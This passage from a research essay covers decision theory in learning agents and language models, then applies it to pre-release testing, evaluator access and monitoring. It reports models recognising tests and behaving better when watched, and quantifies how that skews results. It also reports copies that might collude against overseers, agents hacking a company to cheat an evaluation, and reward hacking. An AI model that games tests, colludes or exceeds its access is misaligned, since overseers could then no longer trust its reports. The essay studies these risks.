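π(aᵢ₊₁) + 4 · 13³ · π(aᵢ) · (π(a₁) − 1/4)(π(a₂) − 1/4)(π(a₃) − 1/4),

where a₁ follows a₃ and the second term applies only if all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally. Near that policy, however, the second term gives the largest bonus to whichever action the agent already takes most, so learning drives the agent away. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent that keeps exploring as it cools will almost surely never converge here.

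They conjecture the same about a simpler game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Playing each move a third of the time is again the only ratifiable policy, and it is also the worst one. When the players choose differently, the agent is equally likely to win or lose, so it averages −4.5. Under this policy they choose differently two thirds of the time, which gives an average of −3. Always playing rock would average 0, because every game would be a draw.

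In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.01 kept changing which move it played most, at longer and longer intervals. This failure to converge happens to help the agent. Its policy is nearly deterministic at any moment, so it mostly draws and loses only about 0.09 per round.

The share of rounds in which the agent takes each action might settle even if the policy never does. Bell and colleagues prove that when these shares settle in a one-state problem, and the learner is nearly deterministic at each step, all actions whose share doesn't shrink to zero must be equally good when the agent always takes them. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so an ε-greedy agent can't settle on a fixed split of its time between the cities.

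### Comparing actions and comparing policies

Other programs adjust the policy directly, moving it in the direction that seems to increase reward. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, that direction depends on how the program estimates the slope of the reward.

One way is to sample actions from the current policy and make the better-rewarded ones more likely. A classic method of this kind, REINFORCE, changes p in proportion to R/p after one-boxing earns a reward R, and in proportion to −R/(1 − p) after two-boxing does. The average change is

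p × (10p)/p − (1 − p) × (10p + 5)/(1 − p) = −5,

so the program learns to two-box. The other way is to try out whole policies. If the agent one-boxes 40% of the time and the predictor has read this, it earns 7 per round on average. At 60% it earns 8. The slope is (8 − 7)/(0.6 − 0.4) = +5, so the program learns to one-box. The two slopes differ by 10, which is the effect of the policy on the forecast.

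| What the program compares | Examples | Slope | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, under the current policy | Q-learning, SARSA, REINFORCE, actor-critic methods, PPO, GRPO | −5 | Two-boxing |
| Policies, each tried after the predictor has read it | Evolution strategies, finite differences, performative policy gradients | +5 | One-boxing |

PPO and GRPO, the methods most associated with training language models, estimate more carefully than REINFORCE how good an action is relative to the alternatives, but they still compare actions. Evolution strategies try slightly altered copies of a policy and move towards those that do best. This works only if the predictor reads each altered copy. If it has read only the original, the altered copies all face the same forecast, and the slope is −5 again.

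Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could instead learn a function that predicts the expected reward of any given policy. They say this avoids the problem in principle, but that it is not yet clear whether it is practical. They also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies instead of actions end up with the policy that evidential decision theory would recommend.

Researchers who study performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it has to predict, draw the same distinction. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better once deployed. Someone who keeps retraining a model on the latest data can converge only to a stable one. Stable models correspond to ratifiable policies, so in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is stable and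 one-boxing is optimal.

### When the predictor shares the agent's random choices

Standard learners have nevertheless learned to one-box. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built environments that contain a simulated copy of the agent. In their Newcomb environment, the copy receives the same training as the agent, and the environment fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. They report that standard learners quickly learn that taking only the opaque box is better.

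The likely explanation is that the copy also makes the same random choices as the agent. Alexander and colleagues adapted standard learners so that identically trained copies act identically, for instance by drawing on the same stored list of random numbers. When such an agent experiments with two-boxing, so does its copy, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. In Bell and colleagues' version, the forecast is an independent draw from the same policy, so an agent that nearly always one-boxes will usually find the box full when it experiments with two-boxing. A learner can therefore discover the value of one-boxing by comparing actions, provided the predictor foresees its experiments.

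Even when the predictor is a perfect copy of the agent, standard learners can do badly if it predicts the agent's response to a different observation. In the Tempting Button environment, a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In the other rooms, the agent's actions have no effect. It loses 1 if its copy would push a button if one were there, and earns 1 otherwise. Always pushing earns an average of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns +0.5. After 100,000 steps, three of the four standard learners were earning between −0.45 and −0.50, and the fourth, PPO, was earning −0.24. Pushing always earns more than not pushing when there is a button, but the resulting losses come in rooms where the agent's actions have no effect.

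Alexander and colleagues also tested a modification that changes only an agent's hypothetical behaviour. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it treats its history as simulated and repeats one fixed action from then on. This never happens in its real history, so there it acts as the original would. The modification still raised the average scores of all four standard learners across 25 environments and their mirror images, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. PPO improved most, from 0.07 to 0.33. Both versions of an agent would score the same in an ordinary environment, so the gain must come from how these environments respond to the simulated copies.

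Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, propose showing an agent what it would do in a hypothetical situation. They imagine training a video-game guard to act as if it can't see a certain player, by penalising it whenever it acts differently than it would if the player were invisible. If the guard can observe that hypothetical action, it should easily learn to avoid the penalty by copying it. They argue for this informally and report no experiment. Showing the agent its hypothetical action wouldn't solve Tempting Button, where an agent without a button in front of it has no action that would help.

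### Agents that start with a model of the dependence

An agent can also one-box because its designers have told it about the predictor. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent using infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to everything they are uncertain about. The agent keeps a set of models. Each model consists of a probability distribution μ over what might happen, a scale factor λ and an offset b, and values a reward function f at

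λE_μ[f] + b.

The offset records the value of possibilities that observations have ruled out, so that new observations don't lead the agent to abandon the plan that seemed best at the start. The agent scores each policy by its lowest value under any model in the set, then picks the policy with the highest score.

This agent switches to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55 in Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, but it did not learn to do so. Its designers gave it the payoffs, the accuracy and the way the forecast depends on the policy, and Aryal and colleagues say that nothing is left to learn in this setting. Because chance is the only source of uncertainty, the worst-case rule has no effect either, and any program that calculated the expected value of each policy would make the same choices.

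The worst-case rule would matter if the agent knew only that the accuracy was between, say, 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing could then be worth as little as 5 and two-boxing as little as 2, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is worth 5.5 whatever the accuracy. An infra-Bayesian agent would therefore toss the coin, whereas an agent that considered all accuracies in this range equally likely would one-box.

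Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a different experiment, which involved no predictor. It had to choose between two options, the better of which might carry a small risk of losing 1,000. When this risk was usually present but an ordinary Bayesian agent initially thought it very unlikely, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Nobody appears to have shown an infra-Bayesian agent learning from experience that something reads its policy.

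*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a more general model that includes themselves. An ordinary Bayesian learner has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and everything else, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions can then be evidence about other agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if it thinks the other player probably runs the same program, its own cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate, so it cooperates.

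The agent doesn't need to be told that such twins exist, because its initial beliefs favour universes with short descriptions, and two copies of one program take less space to describe than two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agent's predictions become accurate and its behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to that agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

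The word "subjective" matters because an agent that always cooperates never finds out what its twin would do if it defected, so its belief that the twin would defect too may go untested. Bell and colleagues' learners test this belief by continuing to experiment with defection. The twin experiments independently and usually cooperates when they defect, so they discover that defecting earns more reward. Meulemans and colleagues' most general agent considers every computable universe, so no computer could run it. They still suggest that it is a useful model of AI systems built on language models, which also predict both their own actions and their observations.

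### When an overseer hands out the rewards

In all these problems the reward comes directly from the boxes or the game, but it may instead come from an overseer who judges what the agent has done. Oesterheld (2019) shows in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that the overseer's decision theory can then replace the agent's own. He considers a predictor that is right 90% of the time and an overseer who sets the agent's reward to an estimate of how much money the agent made.

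If the overseer sees only the act, an evidential overseer rewards one-boxing with 900,000 and two-boxing with 101,000. Even a causal agent will one-box for that reward, because its act causes the reward. A causal overseer calculates what each act would cause, so it always gives 1,000 more for two-boxing, and even an evidential agent will take both boxes. If the overseer sees the money, the reward is the payoff, and the agent's choice depends on its own decision theory.

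| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Two-box | Two-box |
| Causal | Evidential | Two-box | One-box |
| Evidential | Causal | One-box | Two-box |
| Evidential | Evidential | One-box | One-box |

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's behaviour should have the overseer assign rewards before observing the results. This makes the rewards less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer considers both the act and the results, designers must ensure that the agent and the overseer follow the same decision theory.

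Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands its situation, and he leaves open which decision theory real learning algorithms follow. Bell and colleagues partly answer this by proving that value-based learners that converge in their version of Newcomb's problem act like causal agents. If an evidential overseer set the rewards and saw only the act, the reward for each act would not depend on the agent's policy, and Q-learning would instead find that one-boxing earns a higher reward.

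### What language models say

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about decision theory, so researchers can ask them about it. In 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Its current form, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and 130 ask what the model itself favours.

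The 2024 study found that models that understood the theories better were more likely to favour evidential over causal answers. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an online post, reports that one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on general tests of ability, and that every model in an informal test in June 2025 one-boxed. In the post's own tests, models from early 2026 one-boxed, smoked in the smoking lesion problem, and answered "one third" in Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle. Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

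Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports a repeat of the 2024 test on Anthropic's recent models. Models with a better understanding again tended to give more evidential answers, and both understanding and evidential answers increased when a model reasoned for longer. Answers are scored only for agreement with evidential or causal theory, so Anthropic also looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend.

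In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory recommended the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory recommended the same answer as causal theory, and it chose that answer 10 times. One of these cases resembles XOR Blackmail, with a letter from a perfect predictor but a scandal instead of termites. Anthropic suggests that the trend may be towards functional theory, but adds that no expert has labelled what functional theory recommends on these questions, and that realising it was being tested may have influenced the model.

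### What language models choose

A model that endorses one-boxing might still act differently when it has to make a choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and collected ten choices for each setting. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

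| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, reaching "always" at a similarity of 60% to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of choices when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates, even at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

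The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so mainly for their own benefit. A second model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning appealed to individual payoff throughout and rarely to the common good. The idea that similar reasoners will choose alike appeared more often as similarity rose, in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would.

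Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a solution concept called "similarity equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy if it expects the other player to make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 both players must follow the best strategy they could share. Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and a player who switches to defection expects to get 2(1 − b). Cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least one half.

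Some models respond to similarity even when they have little reason to. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. The test used to compute a score made little difference. When models read the other player's answers and reasoning and judged similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high and cooperated more reliably than when they received a score.

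These are choices in a described game, so they are closer to behaviour than opinions are, but the models received no payoff. The instructions also didn't specify whether the similarity came from one player reading the other or from a common cause such as shared training, which an updateless causal agent would need to know. We also can't compare these choices with the opinions in Anthropic's tests, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a different and smaller model than Mythos 5.

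### Training that changes both

Anthropic mentions Alex Mallen's argument that reinforcement learning may push models towards causal decision theory, because many algorithms select for actions that cause high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a 2026 experiment, tested this on Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model. The researchers trained it on 32 descriptions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as the example above.

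At each step, the model answered every description 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then made answers with above-average grades more likely. Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, for a grade of 0.47. Each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, for a grade of 1.6. The average grade is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 cooperate, every grade equals the average of 1, so training changes nothing.

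This is the same conflict as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the model cooperates with probability p. Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so comparing actions gives a slope of −1. But the policy as a whole is worth p, so its slope is +1.

After 70 steps, training had converged and the model had become more likely to defect. In 1,000 samples, it was also 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and only 2 from causal to evidential. Before training, when the model favoured a theory other than causal decision theory, it was usually functional decision theory or a related one.

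The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train a product on such games. They expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in ordinary training with several agents, although there may be far more of that training. They also say that later training might easily reverse the change.

The model's new opinion also depended on the question. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a twin is irrational, which it had never done before training. But it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training, when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma.

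## When do real AI systems face environments that read their policy?

People and programs forecast the behaviour of AI systems, but only some of these forecasts depend on the system's rule. A forecast depends on the rule if the other party's response would change when the rule changed but the system's action on this occasion stayed the same. If a driverless car brakes hard and the driver behind it brakes too, that driver is reacting to the braking, whatever rule produced it, and an ordinary arrow from the action D describes this completely. But if a driver pulls in front of the car because driverless cars always give way, that driver is responding to what the car would do, and would hesitate in front of a car with a different rule, even if the two cars had driven identically up to that moment.

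Hardly anyone outside a company sees its system's rule, so most forecasts rely on the system's past actions. Those actions may matter as evidence of the rule or in their own right. One way to tell is to imagine that the company changes the rule and convinces everyone that it has, while the record stays the same. Drivers who learn that the cars no longer give way will stop pulling in front of them, so the record mattered only as evidence of the rule. By contrast, a bank whose past loans have changed its customers' credit scores can't reverse that change by announcing a new lending rule.

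When a record of past actions serves as evidence, it plays the same role as a simulator's runs. The arrows are Π → past actions → Θ → P, and the path from Π to Θ can be shortened to Π → Θ. This kind of reading is slow, so if a company secretly changes the agent's policy tonight, tomorrow's forecasts will still be about the old one.

| System | What others read | How accurately | When | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
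| Driverless car | How similar cars have reacted to other drivers | Roughly | Over months of driving | Direct edge from the fleet's rule; common cause for a single car |
| Recommender | How it has responded to earlier clicks | Roughly | Over earlier visits | Direct edge, unless users judge it by other services |
| Copies of one model | Often nothing; they share weights | Same weights, but different inputs | No reading needed | Common cause; direct edge in a logical-causal model |
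| Model tested before release | Its behaviour in tests | Well only where tests resemble use | Before release | Direct edge if released unchanged; otherwise common cause |
| Model with inspected internals | Its internal activity while it runs | Partly | During an audit or during the action itself | As for tests in an audit; no policy-reading edge for a live monitor |

### Driverless cars and recommenders

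Bell and colleagues cite reports from 2016 and 2020 of human drivers bullying cautious driverless cars. They treat this as a version of Newcomb's problem in which giving way corresponds to two-boxing. Giving way is the better act once another driver has started to pull in, but a rule of always giving way encourages drivers to pull in.

Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose that each time a driver tries to pull in, the car loses 10 seconds if it gives way. If it holds its ground, it loses the equivalent of 30 seconds, counting the added risk of a crash. Drivers try this 8 times per trip with cars that always give way and twice with cars that always hold their ground. The losses per trip are then 80 seconds for giving way and 60 for holding firm, although giving way is better by 20 seconds on each occasion. A compromise would be worse than either. If the number of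 attempts falls in a straight line as the car holds firm more often, a car that does so half the time faces 5 attempts at an average cost of 20 seconds, for a total of 100. (These figures count only the car's own losses and leave out the danger to everyone else.)

The other drivers need only a rough idea of the rule. Holding firm is better whenever they try to cut in more than three times as often on cars that give way as on cars that hold firm. They don't have to respond rationally either, since the definition of a Newcomblike decision process covers any dependence on the policy, even if drivers cut in out of irritation. But they must be able to learn the rule, and Bell and colleagues note that it may matter whether a car's policy is simple enough for people to predict. If other drivers can't tell a subtle new rule from the old one, the company gains nothing through their forecast.

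The direct edge to the drivers' forecast comes from the rule of the whole fleet. If a mechanic reprograms one car, the forecast does not change, because drivers who recognise the model will still expect it to behave like the others they have seen. The fleet's software is a common cause of the car's rule and the forecast, because it normally determines that rule and has already shaped what drivers expect.

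Recommender systems face something similar from their users. Bell and colleagues describe a user who wants to watch a cat video but doesn't click on it, because they predict that the system would then fill their recommendations with cat videos. If the company changed the system so that a single click had little effect on later recommendations, and users knew this, the same video in the same position would get more clicks. The success of a recommendation therefore depends on how the system responds to clicks as well as on what it recommends.

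An experiment that varies only which videos people see would miss this effect, because all participants would have the same expectations about the system. The company would have to change the rule for some users and wait for them to notice. Some might never notice, because their expectations come from other services or from what they have read about recommenders in general. Their forecasts may still be accurate, but those forecasts would not change if this system's rule changed, so for them there is no policy-reading edge.

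### Copies that work together

Developers often run many copies of a model at once. Suppose one copy writes a program and another reviews it, seeing only the program. If someone changed the writer's policy but the writer still produced the same program, the reviewer would respond in the same way. The reviewer is therefore reacting to the writer's action and does not read its policy.

The two copies' behaviour is still related, because the trained weights are a common cause of both rules, like the source code in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Their actions are less closely related than the word "copy" suggests, since the writer and the reviewer have different instructions, see different files and make different random choices. To use the similarity, the reviewer would have to work out what it would have done in the writer's position, which means forecasting the response to a particular observation.

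This matters for some AI safety proposals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that several of them have AI agents police one another, in the hope that mutual defection will keep them honest. Agents that reason as evidential or functional decision theorists might instead cooperate with their copies and collude against their human overseers.

Large groups of agents already act together. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation. But agents that can exchange messages don't have to rely on similarity, because they can coordinate by reacting to what the others write. Better evidence would come from agents that share a model, can't communicate, and have something to gain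 by acting alike. The experiments in which language models cooperated more with players described as similar come closest, though the models received no payoff.

### What a test before release can cover

Pre-release testing counts as policy reading because changing a model's rule before a test changes the results, even if the model would act the same way on some later occasion. The developer may use the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further.

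A test samples a model's rule only in situations that look like the test. If the model can't distinguish tests from real use, its rule can't differ between them, so the forecast covers both. The forecast constrains only the part of the rule that applies to tests if the model can tell them apart.

Between these extremes, we can calculate how far the forecast might be wrong. Suppose that in each situation the model forms a guess about whether it is in a test. It guesses "test" with probability h in tests and probability f in real use. It behaves well with probability x after guessing "test" and probability y after guessing "real use". If tests and use are otherwise alike, the rates of good behaviour are

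- in tests: hx + (1 − h)y
- in real use: fx + (1 − f)y

and the difference between them is

(h − f)(x − y).

The first factor measures how well the model recognises tests, and the second measures how much its behaviour depends on its guess. If h is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the test could overstate good behaviour by up to 70 percentage points. But if the model behaves well 100% of the time after guessing "test" and 90% of the time after guessing "real use", the error is only 7 points, so an evaluator learns little from the recognition rate alone.

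The forecast can also influence the best rule when the agent recognises most simulations. Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent once and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent never mistakes a real choice for a simulation, and it recognises a simulation with probability h. It needs a rule for choices that seem real. One-boxing in those choices gains an expected $1,000,000 × (1 − h) through unrecognised simulations and costs $1,000 in the real choice, so it is the better rule unless the agent recognises more than 99.9% of simulations.

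The error formula covers only situations that occur both in testing and in use. If a model will manage a power station but nobody has tested it on anything similar, the tests don't sample that part of its rule, and the evaluator has to extrapolate.

### How often models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) directly measured how well models distinguish tests from real use. Models judged 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The score was the probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than on chats.

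For a simple yes-or-no guess, this score equals (1 + h − f)/2, so a score of 0.83 means h − f is 0.66. The tests could then overstate good behaviour by at most 66 percentage points. This limit is generous because the researchers asked the models to look for signs of a test, which a model at work may not do.

Spontaneous recognition is harder to measure. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in about 13% of the transcripts produced by an automated auditor, the model said it might be in a test. This count misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes examples from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text revealed cases in which the model believed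 it was in a test but didn't say so. The paper confirms these case studies with other methods, but they don't show how common silent recognition is.

There is also evidence that x and y differ. Apollo Research tests models for scheming against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. One joint paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested, so their test results would have been too favourable.

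These figures are all for models from 2025 or early 2026, which several newer generations have since replaced. They show that recognition is common enough to matter, but they can't give the values of h and f for a model a company is testing now.

### How much evaluators can see

Until recently, most outside evaluators saw only how a model responded to their tests. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

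In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

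OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research nonprofit Transluce as assessors. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

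Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them under control. Its four questions concern different parts of the graph:

- **Does training reward subversion?** This examines a cause of the rule Π.
- **Can tests provoke it?** This samples the rule through simulated actions.
- **Has it happened inside OpenAI?** This examines the record of past actions.
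- **Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?** This concerns what happens inside the model between an observation and an action.

Using several kinds of evidence helps because they don't all have the same weaknesses. A model's guess about whether it is being tested can distort the second kind, but it can't alter the training data that evaluators inspect. However, people can't reliably predict from training data what rule a model will learn, and evidence from training may concern a version of the model that later training has changed.

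The new access also has limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that six weeks of access to a handful of models isn't comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the four choices but concludes that the arrangement doesn't fulfil that promise. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agreed.

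The people whose response matters may also not see what an evaluator reads. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government or customer who reads the report has to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, some of which METR says has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

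### Reading a model's internals

Evaluators could avoid the problem of recognition if they could read a model's rule from its weights without running it, but nobody can do this for a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how neural networks work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

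The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of the more practical approach. A running language model's internal state consists of long lists of numbers called activations. The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

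This doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, although the researchers found that they became more informative during training. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

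Activations exist only while a model is running, so reading them is different from reading the rule. An evaluator who reads them during an audit learns more from each test, including whether the model has recognised it as a test. This could help the evaluator estimate h, but they still sample the rule one situation at a time.

When a monitor watches a model at work, there is no policy-reading edge. For example, Goodfire has built probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). If someone changed the model's policy but left its activations and action on this occasion the same, the probe would respond the same way. The graph therefore needs a node for the activations, with one arrow to the action and another to the monitor. The monitor may correctly predict the action by raising an alarm before the model has finished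 acting, but it responds to the start of that action, not to what the model would do in other circumstances.

The model's designers may still face a policy-reading environment. If a company decides whether to keep using a model based on how often the monitor raises an alarm, the alarm rate reflects the model's policy, just as a driverless car's road record reflects the car's policy.

Companies are turning to internal monitoring partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests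 AI systems, adds in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. So developers have more ways to read a model than before, but it is not clear that their forecasts are becoming more accurate.

### Is the edge strong enough to matter?

A sceptic may accept that people read AI systems' policies but doubt that this often changes which policy is best. Bell and colleagues themselves think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Most of what surrounds a driverless car, such as the road and the traffic lights, either responds only to the car's actions or doesn't respond to the car.

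Forecasts may also be too coarse to reflect one system's rule. In the driving example, suppose that people can't tell one company's driverless cars from another's, so they react to how often driverless cars in general hold firm. If a company with a tenth of the cars switches to holding firm while all the others always give way, attempts fall only from 8 per trip to 7.4. Its loss per trip rises from 80 seconds to 222, because it now loses 30 seconds to each attempt. Switching alone would save time only for a company with more than 89% of the cars, even though all the companies would lose less time if they all held firm.

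Even an accurate forecast of an agent's policy may affect the outcome too little to change which policy is best. Suppose that a recommender can respond to a click by flooding the user with similar videos, which leads to 4 views, or by recommending only a few, which leads to 2. Flooding is better unless it makes users less than half as likely to click. Some people do avoid the cat video for fear of being flooded, but probably not half of them. The recommender's large number of users doesn't change this, because it multiplies the views from both policies equally.

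The sceptic's argument is much weaker when someone reads a particular system and bases an important decision on what they find. The accuracy threshold in Newcomb's problem, 1/2 + b/(2B), is close to one half when much more depends on the forecast than on the act, as can easily happen in pre-release tests. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $100 million to its developer, and that a model which exaggerates its abilities to customers would earn $1 million more. If honest models pass the test 90% of the time, honesty is the better rule as long as exaggerating models pass less than 89.1% of the time, so a test that could barely tell the two apart would be enough.

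If a model can recognise the test, this margin shrinks but may not disappear. Suppose the test would pass only half of the models that exaggerate in every situation. If a model recognises the test 80% of the time and exaggerates only when it doesn't, there is a fifth as much exaggeration to detect, so the pass rate might be about 82%. Honesty would still be worth $90 million, compared with at most about $83 million for exaggerating.

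These are the developer's payoffs, and a model's own behaviour may not reflect them. Apollo Research reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the person or program grading them prefers over what users ask for. But a grader that scores each action as it comes is responding to the action rather than the policy. Most current training methods also compare actions instead of whole policies, so they miss how a policy affects forecasts. In the release example, the developer would have to compare the two rules itself and choose which one to train into the model.
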